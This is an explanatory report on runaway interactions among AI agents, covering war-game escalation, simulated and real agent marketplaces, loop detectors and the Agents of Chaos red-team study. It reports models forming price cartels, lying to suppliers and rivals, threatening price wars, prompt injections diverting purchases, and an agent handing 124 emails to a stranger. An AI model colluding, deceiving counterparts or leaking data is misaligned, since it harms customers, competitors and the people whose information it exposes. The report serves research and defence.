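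The post is useful evidence about runaway behavior because it describes a real product, and its developers had little reason to invent embarrassing faults. But it does not report how often the 50-subagent runs occurred or how much each change helped. The published design also limits one kind of growth, because the lead agent waits for each group of subagents to finish before continuing. The number of agents therefore rises through successive decisions by one model, and a single cap could stop the increase.

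### Escalation in simulated conflict

Agents can also escalate a conflict without making any factual error. Researchers have studied this mostly through war games in which language models play the leaders of rival states. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was presented.

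Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran longer games in which each side could learn from the other's behavior. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither model saw the other's current choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

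Twenty of the 21 games reached 450 or above, the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, and 76 percent reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. Fewer than 20 games may have involved the actual use of a nuclear weapon, because the range above 450 also includes actions called "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and "Final Nuclear Warning". No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of actions at the nuclear level.

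As with the two booksellers' programs, the number of moves per turn stayed constant while the stakes rose. The game could also turn a mistake into something both sides had to act on. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that replaced it with a more severe one. The side responsible knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action and had to guess the intent. Two of the three cases of full nuclear war resulted from such accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

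The rules of the game may explain much of this behavior. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the models had little to gain by conceding. They saw the results of earlier turns and could learn that restraint lost them territory. GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in games without a deadline, lost all four that it played against other models. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One leader's profile specified high risk tolerance and a threat of massive retaliation, and some scenarios included a warning to the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again.

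Part of this objection is that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave as they did. Payne replies that the same state profiles led to very different games. In one scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, such as alerts and posturing. The models also kept their styles when they switched sides. Payne argues that if they had merely been imitating the Cold War, they should have managed their crises more carefully, as the real leaders did.

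The reply shows that the choice of model matters, but the scenario could also matter a lot. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne attributes the change to time pressure but acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the two causes are hard to separate. With only 21 games, chance could also explain some of the differences.

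Payne's games are strong evidence that models will escalate when the rules reward it, but much weaker evidence that they would escalate in a crisis where both sides could gain from backing down. A stronger test would keep the same states, models and deadline but remove the territorial reward for taking the more extreme action. If the models still escalated, that reward could not be the reason. It would also help to test them in situations where both sides can gain from restraint, such as the arms-control scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

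## Marketplaces in which agents buy from and sell to each other

Both sides can gain from a sale, which was rarely possible in Payne's war games. Negotiation also ends once the buyer pays, so markets should be less prone to endless loops than open-ended conversation. But sellers can keep adjusting their prices in response to each other, as two booksellers did on Amazon in 2011, or agree to keep prices high.

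### A simulated market with up to 400 agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran it with invented data on contractors and on Mexican restaurants. One customer, for example, wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

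A customer's agent searches a catalog and writes to the businesses it finds. A business's agent can reply with text or with a structured offer that lists items and prices, which the customer's agent accepts by paying. Businesses cannot search for customers, so the customer's agent starts every exchange.

The study measures each purchase from the customer's side:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 for them at a restaurant that meets the whole request gains $22 − $10 = $12. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, the same meal counts as a $10 loss. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

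The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as smaller open ones. When the software gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the proprietary models still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores its amenities.

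Longer lists of search results reduced welfare. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 lowered it by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

### How a preference for the first offer could start a race

Part of the explanation may be that the agents seldom compared offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 percent of cases and rarely the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the smallest advantage in their results is below that range. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent,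 a ratio of 4.5.

Order mattered much less in the search results. The stronger models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of position. If the offers in the timing test were just as similar, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one. The drop in welfare with longer lists is better evidence of harm. The researchers suggest that an agent with more results contacts more unsuitable businesses, so its first offer is more likely to come from one of them, and the agent then accepts that offer.

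This habit could lead sellers to compete on response speed instead of quality. Suppose three restaurants each sell a $12 meal with $7 of ingredients, which leaves $5, and 100 customers' agents choose as GPT-4.1 did. The restaurant that answers third sells about 13 meals and earns $67. Better food would bring it few extra sales, because most agents accept another offer before comparing. Suppose instead that it spends $2 less on ingredients for each meal and uses the money to answer first. It still makes $5 a meal, but it sells 60 meals and earns $300.

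The other two restaurants then have the same reason to spend less on ingredients. Once all three have done so and answer equally fast, each sells about 33 meals, the same as if they had split the customers evenly at the start. Every customer now pays $12 for a meal with $5 of ingredients. The number of messages stays the same, while spending on speed rises. The competition ends when replies cannot get any faster or the food no longer meets the customers' stated requirements.

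Bansal and colleagues observed that agents preferred the first offers they received, but did not observe sellers racing to reply faster. Their markets were static, so sellers could not learn from lost orders or invest in faster replies. They say the preference could lead to a race for speed and suggest repeated markets as an extension. A platform might prevent the race by holding all offers for a fixed time and delivering them together, since the stronger models showed little preference for offers based on their position in a list.

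Sellers can also try to win sales by deception. The researchers added five kinds of manipulative text to business descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Two were prompt injections, text disguised as instructions to the model. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the manipulative business usually averaged less than one payment out of a possible three, although with Gemini it averaged 1.6 for restaurants under the stronger injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injections often diverted every payment to the manipulator. Resistance to manipulation evidently doesn't prevent hasty buying, because Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant model and also one of the two most inclined to take the first offer.

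### Competing vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test from Andon Labs, several models run simulated vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on the real shop in Project Vend. The Arena extends the company's single-player test, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. A *Vending-Bench 2* run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

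Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the latest edition, in which those three models played four games against each other. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. None of the models joined a price agreement, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

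The three models were less honest with their suppliers, and Grok also lied to its rivals. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and then told another supplier it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the false price.

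Price agreements were common in the July edition, in which Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell bottled drinks, which cost them $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it lowered its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched the lower price. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the test's management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

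Simple arithmetic shows why the agreement was hard to keep. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the lowest price:

All three charge $2.15: 10 × $0.65 = $6.50 each

One charges $2.14: 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 for that seller, nothing for the others

All three charge $2.14: 10 × $0.64 = $6.40 each

A one-cent cut almost triples a seller's profit for a day, and matching it costs the others very little. If each match led to another one-cent cut the next day, the price would reach $1.50 after 65 days, and below that every sale loses money. This limits how far a price war can go, whereas nothing limited how high the two Amazon programs could raise their prices.

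Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six of its games. It also sold inventory to its rivals, offered them discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. Opus at one point recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later made similar proposals.

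Despite these tactics, Opus 5 finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. TechRepublic presents Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as a result of the competition, but that figure comes from the single-player test.

The behavior has varied a great deal among Anthropic's models:

- Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated a rise in the price of bottled water to $3 and sent competitors to expensive suppliers, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.
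- Opus 4.8 still joined price agreements, but less than earlier models, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports.
- Fable 5 was the only model to start one when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

Opus 5 then colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 in none, so a result for one model doesn't reliably predict how its successor will behave. The rivals also changed between editions, which may have contributed to the difference because a cartel needs at least two willing members.

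The rules of the test gave the agents little reason to behave well. They had to make more money than their competitors, and management answered every complaint with the same automatic acknowledgment and never intervened. The agents also knew they were in a simulation. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers acknowledged this and regarded the results more as individual observations than as a firm basis for comparing models. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

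### Real goods and unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in real goods that the company ran among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and bargained in Slack, and no human approved the deals.

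Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The company revealed which copy counted only after a survey, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Opus represented everyone in that copy, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

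Participants with the stronger model, Opus, did better. In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users. For items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

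The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The loops on Amazon and Wikipedia ended because somebody noticed a problem. Small, steady losses to a better negotiator could continue much longer, because each deal looks fair by itself.

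Project Deal produced no runaway interaction, partly because of its rules. The software went through the agents in random order and let each one post, make an offer or close a deal, so a message did not trigger an immediate reply and a busy negotiation could not increase the number of turns. Budgets and the supply of goods were also limited. In the longest exchange Anthropic describes, two agents negotiated a free day with an employee's dog, and one invented a story about moving into a new home. The agents still reached an agreement, and the two employees and the dog met as arranged.

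The agents did make some purchasing mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, an error he would probably have caught if asked to confirm the purchase. In the Microsoft market, the open model Qwen3-14B sometimes bought far too much, with no apparent basis for its choices. This overbuying was a fault in one agent's purchasing and did not set off a growing exchange with the sellers.

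### Fixed pricing rules and bargaining in language

The vending agents could discuss their prices, unlike the two programs on Amazon, neither of which could ask why the other's price had risen or propose that both stop. This allowed the vending agents to form agreements, make threats and invent competing quotes.

Agents that can discuss prices don't necessarily judge them well. Futurism quotes an Andon Labs report that GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

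A system can combine the two approaches by letting agents talk while ordinary code sets the price. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration of this kind. The buyer gives the program a private spending limit B, and the seller submits a private minimum S. The program takes U, the lower of B and the catalog price. If S is no higher than U, the price is

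(U + S)/2

For a trip with a catalog price of $1,050, a buyer's limit of $1,000 and a seller's minimum of $910, the program sets a price of $955, halfway between the buyer's limit and the seller's minimum. It calculates the price only once, so the price cannot climb over a series of replies. Sellers can still gain by misstating their minimum. A seller that claimed to need $990 would receive $995, but would risk losing the sale if the buyer's limit were below $990. Cognizant, which sells technology services, demonstrates how to take the choice of price away from language models, but does not show how competing companies would use the program.

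### Limits of simulated and small markets

The simulated customers in the Microsoft study valued any complete order at twice its average price and did not learn from earlier purchases. Real customers might stop using a restaurant after a poor meal, which would reduce the reward for answering first. Because the study did not include repeated purchases, it cannot show whether this would prevent a race for speed.

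Shopping agents already in use may also choose differently. *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on how to sell to agents, covers 11,307 runs with four of them. One agent, Muse, viewed only three product pages on average when it used a browser. An agent that reads existing pages does not wait for offers, so a seller's response time should matter less. But when one agent picked a product, there was a 73 percent chance that at least one other agent picked it too. A simulated market of independent customers could miss the effect of many similar agents choosing the same seller at once.

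The number of participants also affects price agreements. Three vending operators must maintain an agreement among only three pairs of rivals, while the 99 businesses in the smaller Microsoft market form 4,851 pairs. Larger cartels are usually harder to sustain, but agents can easily send thousands of messages, which could help them coordinate. The Arena's games had only three sellers, so they cannot show which effect would be stronger.

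A simulated year gives the vending agents time to make and break agreements, but Andon Labs has run only a few games with each set of models. Even if a cartel formed in a quarter of all games, a set of four games would include no cartels about 32 percent of the time. Project Deal lasted one week among colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The Microsoft market had no resale, so buyers could not bid up a price in the hope of reselling, as speculators do when bots on X launch tokens.

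## Loops that change their wording, and why simple detectors miss them

A program can easily detect a price that rises by 27 percent a day, because it only has to compare two numbers. In a semantic loop, agents keep asking each other for the same thing in new words, so no number rises and every message looks like ordinary work. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which defines common agent failures, classifies a run as a loop if one stretch repeats the actions or intent of the previous stretch without advancing the task. Applying this definition requires judging meaning, so software that only compares text can miss a semantic loop. Such rewording is also common outside the laboratory. On Moltbook, replies increasingly rephrase earlier content as threads get deeper, according to *Form Without Function* (2026).

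### Exact matches and hop counts

Exact-match loop detection stops a process when a message, call or state repeats exactly. The program usually stores a hash of each message, a short code computed from the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, but changing even one comma almost always changes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating an agent as stuck when its last three outputs or file states are identical.

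A hop count does not depend on what a message contains. Each message carries a number one higher than that of the message it answers, and the software stops replying at a limit, say 20. Mail servers have long used a similar count to stop messages they keep forwarding to each other. The method works only if every program passes the number on. An agent that wakes on a timer and opens a new thread restarts the count at 1. A hop count also limits only the length of a chain, not the number of branches. If every message sets off two replies, a limit of 20 allows 2^20 − 1 messages, or about a million.

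Popular frameworks for building agents rely mostly on fixed rules of this kind. *The cognitive companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reports that LangGraph stops a run after 25 steps by default and that OpenHands checks for five patterns of stagnation. AutoGen lets developers combine message and token limits with a search for certain text.

### Literal repeats are still common

Exact-match detection can still catch many repeated failures. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave 24 tasks in a simulated office to an agent running on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Of the agent's failed tool calls, 31 percent were byte-for-byte repeats of a call that had already failed in the same run. Gumaan found no further repeats after putting each call's arguments into a standard order. In one run, the agent sent the same faulty file-writing command five times in a row.

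These loops arise partly because the software around the model normally adds the failed call and the error message to the context. Gumaan measured the effect in six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward. About 83 percent of the underlying effect came from the presence of the call's text, whether or not the accompanying message reported a failure. The same self-reinforcement draws two chatting models into repetition.

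Some obvious remedies did not work. Telling the agent not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect. Deleting the failed attempt from the context raised the share of repeats to 80 percent. The model always chose the most probable next token, so it made the same call when it received the same context again.

Preventing the model from writing a call that had already failed cut repeats to 8 percent, but the agent still solved only 42 percent of its tasks, the same as before. Blocking a literal loop can turn it into one that changes its wording. In one of these runs, the agent kept the faulty command and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. A detector that hashes calls treats each new version as a different call, and so does one that counts repeated calls and ignores only the order of their arguments.

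Gumaan's tests involved a single agent retrying tools, so these were not runaway interactions between agents. The larger models in the tests copied less, and the study did not include frontier models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also found literal repeats, where one model called the same tool with the same arguments for at least three turns in a row in 12.4 percent of its samples. When *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analyzing genetic sequences, detected repeated calls, it prompted the model to summarize its results, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases.

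An agent that repeats itself can still complete its task. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found that an agent took the same action in the same state at least three times in 44 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, which are set in a simulated household. The agent still completed 14 of those 44 tasks, and a detector that ended runs at the third occurrence would have prevented those successes. In two other sets of tasks, it would have prevented 3 successes among 64 flagged runs and 7 among 51.

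### Six messages about one number

Suppose an analyst agent is writing a quarterly report and needs a checking agent to approve each figure. The checker may approve a figure only after seeing its source. The analyst has the figure but cannot open the accounting file it came from, and neither agent has instructions to ask a person.

The analyst begins with "Please confirm March revenue of $412,000." The checker replies that it will once it has the source. The analyst then asks, "Could you verify the $412,000 we booked for March?" The checker answers that it first needs to see where the number comes from. The analyst explains that the report still needs a sign-off on last month's sales, and the checker offers to sign off as soon as the analyst shares the underlying data. The agents have made no progress since the second message.

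A good detector should stop this exchange without stopping useful ones. In one useful exchange, the analyst has all the sources and requests approval for twelve monthly figures one at a time, changing only the month and the amount. In another, it asks ten times in the same words whether a slow data export has finished, and the answer is "not yet" until the last time. The table shows what each method does in the three cases.

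| Method | Loop over the March figure | Twelve monthly approvals | Ten checks on an export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each message | never stops it | lets it finish | stops it at message 3 |
| Hop limit of 20 | stops it after message 20 | stops it after ten months | lets it finish |
| Embedding similarity above 0.85 | stops it at message 3 | stops it at message 3 | stops it at message 3 |
| Four messages without a change in task state | stops it after message 6 | lets it finish | stops it after message 4 |
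| Spending cap of $1 | stops it at message 54 | lets it finish | lets it finish |

The six messages have six different hashes, so a detector that looks for repeated hashes could miss the loop for thousands of messages. Comparing individual words doesn't help much. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counts reasoning as stagnant when two consecutive steps share more than 75 percent of their words, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both steps. The analyst's first two requests in the loop share only "March" and the amount, which is 2 words out of 13, or 15 percent. Two of the monthly requests share 4 words out of 8, or 50 percent, so this measure rates the useful exchange as more repetitive than the loop.

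The hop count is only 6 after six messages. A limit of 5 would have stopped the loop, but it would also stop every useful exchange of more than five messages.

**Embeddings.** Texts with similar meanings have similar lists of numbers as their embeddings. Programs usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

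Suppose the analyst's second request scores 0.88 for similarity to its first. A threshold of 0.85 would stop the loop at the third message. But two monthly approval requests are worded almost identically and might score 0.96, so it would stop them too. A threshold of 0.90 would miss the loop and still stop the approval requests. The method is better suited to free conversation, where successive messages in a loop often converge and no task requires similar requests.

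To track task state, the software records the facts that matter to the task, such as whether the checker has approved the figure and what it still needs. The second message adds a missing source to the record, and the next four change nothing. In the monthly exchange, every approval changes the record, so the work continues.

This test depends on what the record contains. If the record includes the number of requests sent, every message changes it and the test misses the loop. A test that looked only for change would also have missed the two booksellers' programs, which produced a new price in every cycle, and the nine-day conversation in the Agents of Chaos study, which kept producing new content. The test can also wrongly flag an agent that is making progress, such as one that reads forty documents before it writes anything down.

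*DeLoop* (2026) avoids part of the problem by counting a step as a repeat only if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers searches for an unvisited server, forgets to mark it as visited and finds it two more times. Under this rule, checking the export again would count as a repeat if the answer was still "not yet", but not if it included a new percentage.

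Suppose each message has 200 tokens, and tokens cost $3 per million to read and $15 per million to write, without a cache. Each message costs more than the one before because the agent rereads the whole conversation before replying. The six messages cost about 3 cents in total. A $1 spending cap allows 53 messages, and a $5 cap allows 124.

The cap is the only method in the table that ends the loop and lets both useful exchanges finish, although it would also end a longer useful exchange. But if every incoming message starts a new run with its own $1 budget, the cap has no effect until a single message costs $1, which happens only after more than 1,600 messages.

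### Measured error rates

The problem with the monthly approvals also occurs in practice. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, built a system in which a supervisor agent directs one agent that searches the web and another that looks up stocks. They collected 1,575 runs and labeled 57 as bad cycles, in which the agents either hit the step limit or kept regenerating information they already had.

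Comparing embeddings with a threshold of 0.85 caught 52 of the 57 but also flagged 267 healthy runs. Stock-price data was a major cause of these false alarms, because two companies' price histories can have very similar embeddings even when the prices differ substantially.

The researchers also looked for sequences of three or more steps that recurred unusually often within a run. The published rates imply that this caught about 50 bad cycles and raised roughly 115 false alarms. They then combined the methods, comparing embeddings only when the step sequence had raised an alarm. This caught about 49 cycles with about 30 false alarms.

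Even the combined method could produce mostly false alarms where loops are rarer than in this collection, in which 3.6 percent of runs were bad cycles. If it made errors at the same rates on 10,000 runs containing 50 loops, it would catch 43 of them and flag about 200 healthy runs, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

The figures are also probably optimistic, because George and colleagues reported the thresholds that worked best on these same runs. Their definition of a bad cycle covers repeated actions with identical outputs, so the test provides little evidence about loops that change their wording. The combined method can also catch a loop only after it produces a recurring sequence of steps.

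Tests from 2026 mostly don't measure whether detectors catch loops that change their wording. Khan and Khan trained a monitor on a model's internal activity and report an AUROC of 0.84, the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 0.5. They had only 35 examples with approximate labels, and the monitor grouped looping together with drifting off topic and getting stuck. In another version, a second call to the model checked the agent's recent steps. This reduced repetition by 52 to 62 percent on tasks prone to loops and used about 11 percent more computing.

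Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a combined cycle detector on customer-service tasks, where most failures came from agents giving up too early. Its AUROC was 0.67, below the 0.72 they got by counting steps. An agent can give up without repeating anything, so this result shows that a cycle detector is a poor general alarm for failure, but it doesn't show how well the detector finds loops.

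*CURA* (2026) tests a rule for detecting loops in agents that operate a computer. The rule flags a sequence of three actions that recurs at least three times over more than 40 steps, with few new actions near the end. It matched human reviewers' judgments on 12 of 15 long runs, a sample so small that the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55 to 93 percent. The rule wrongly flagged an agent that was formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches. *CURA* concludes that a practical detector needs evidence of progress, such as changes to files.

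No 2026 test yet seems to report both how many paraphrased loops between agents a detector catches and how many useful exchanges it wrongly stops. The results from George and colleagues are the closest substitute.

Another language model can judge whether a loop is making progress, but this can use more tokens than it saves. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, had one agent write answers to 60 questions and another criticize them for up to six rounds. Stopping when the embeddings of successive drafts barely changed cut token use by 38 percent, with no detectable loss of quality. When a model also scored every draft, token use rose to more than twice that of the full six rounds. Simply stopping after three rounds cut token use by 53 percent, more than either method of judging the content, again with no detectable loss of quality.

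Some systems reduce expense by calling the judge only after a simple rule raises an alarm. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), the judge reads a summary of a coding agent's last 24 actions and is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. *CANDID* (2026) uses a similar second check for agents that operate a screen. The second check should reduce false alarms, but loops that the first rule misses never reach the judge. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) responds to a detected pattern with a message suggesting a different strategy, so a false alarm uses a few tokens instead of ending the agent's work.

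### Repeated steps and missed endings

A person reading the record of a failed run can recognize repetition that software missed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems. One is step repetition, which George and colleagues describe as a symptom of cycles. In another, agents do not know the conditions for ending their work and continue when they should stop. *EDGE* (2026) uses the same categories to repair failed runs, and its instructions for this failure include determining whether the agent should stop.

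Repeated steps can have several causes, each needing a different remedy. The analyst may ask again because the checker's answer is no longer in its context. Storing the answer would fix this, and the taxonomy has a separate category for losing the conversation history. If the analyst still has the answer but cannot supply the source, it needs a rule for when to give up and ask a person. A turn limit ends the exchange in both cases but does not get the figure approved.

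Shrivastava's experiment shows that a developer's planned stopping rule can fail. One rule let a run stop early if the critic's reply began with "APPROVED", but on all 60 questions the run lasted the full six rounds. An agent may also decide to stop without being able to. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model had written by turn 71 that it was giving up, then repeated that statement as the run continued.

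The taxonomy describes how these systems fail, but a list of failure types cannot show how often loops occur in ordinary use.

### Searching code for loops without limits

Developers can also look for missing limits before an agent runs. Hou and colleagues built a scanner for this, called IAL-Scan. It translates programs written with any of eight agent frameworks into a common list of loops, model calls, updates to stored text, exits and limits, then builds a graph showing which steps can lead to which.

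The graph has to include connections that do not appear as ordinary loops in the code. For example, a developer may register a tool in one place while the framework calls it from another. In a group chat, the framework passes one agent's message to the next, so the exchange can repeat even though the developer never wrote a loop.

The scanner then searches the graph for feedback paths, which are sets of steps that can lead back to themselves. It keeps those that can repeatedly call a model, use a tool or add to the stored text, and determines what controls whether each one continues. It does not count an exit as a limit if the exit depends on the model's output. It also does not count a cap on each run of a writing agent if an evaluator can keep starting new runs.

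Hou and colleagues applied the scanner to 6,549 Python projects from GitHub and found 340 candidate paths in 264 of them. A language model, GPT-5.5, helped reduce these to 74 alerts. Human reviewers confirmed 68 as failures, in 47 projects. In the other six, a limit covered the path in a form the scanner had not recognized.

Of the 68 failures, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were chats among several agents with no limit on turns. The last kind is the most relevant to runaway interaction. One confirmed failure was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. Whenever the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on attempts.

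In this study, a confirmed failure means that the code permits an endless loop, not that anyone observed one. The 47 projects make up 0.7 percent of the total, but that figure doesn't measure how many projects have agents that loop in use. In many of the 47, the agents may always stop after a few rounds because the model happens to produce the output that ends the loop.

The true number of projects with such code may also be higher. The reviewers checked the results of two other methods and found seven failures that the scanner had missed. Those methods covered only the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate, so the remaining 6,285 had no second check. The language-model filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same candidates.

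The study excludes cases where the lack of progress is evident only from the meaning of the messages, because source code cannot show whether future messages will advance a task. If the analyst and the checker worked in a group chat limited to 100 turns, the scanner would correctly report a limit, but the agents could still paraphrase the same request for another 94 messages. If they belonged to two companies and communicated by email, each company's code would contain only half of the loop, and a scan of either project could miss it.

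## A live red-team study: Agents of Chaos

Scanning source code can find a loop without a limit, but whether the loop runs depends on who writes to the agent and what they ask. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents of Chaos* with a live red-team exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. In February 2026 they gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own machines, and let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. The project started as a "fun weekend experiment", according to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*.

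The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, stored files, tools and a scheduler. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual machine that ran around the clock and talked with its owner, other people and other agents on the chat platform Discord. Each could run any command through its machine's command line and edit the text files that held its memory and operating instructions.

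This was looser than OpenClaw's security advice, under which the agents are not meant for several users and strangers should not have direct access to the agents' chat channels. The researchers also removed the default restrictions on tools. The results therefore apply best to agents whose owners are equally permissive. Many of the sixteen case studies concern privacy or impersonation. In one, Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a stranger who claimed to be short of time.

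### Messages, heartbeats and scheduled jobs

An OpenClaw agent acts when someone writes to it, when a heartbeat occurs, or when a scheduled job runs. A heartbeat is a periodic check, by default every 30 minutes, in which the software prompts the agent to follow a checklist stored in a file. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed phrase, which the software discards. A scheduled job, or cron job, runs at set times, such as seven every morning. It can run in a separate session and post its result to a chosen channel.

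If two agents act only when they receive a message, their exchange ends when one of them doesn't reply. A heartbeat or a scheduled job can restart it. The agents could also edit the heartbeat checklist and create scheduled jobs, so a conversation could change when they would next act.

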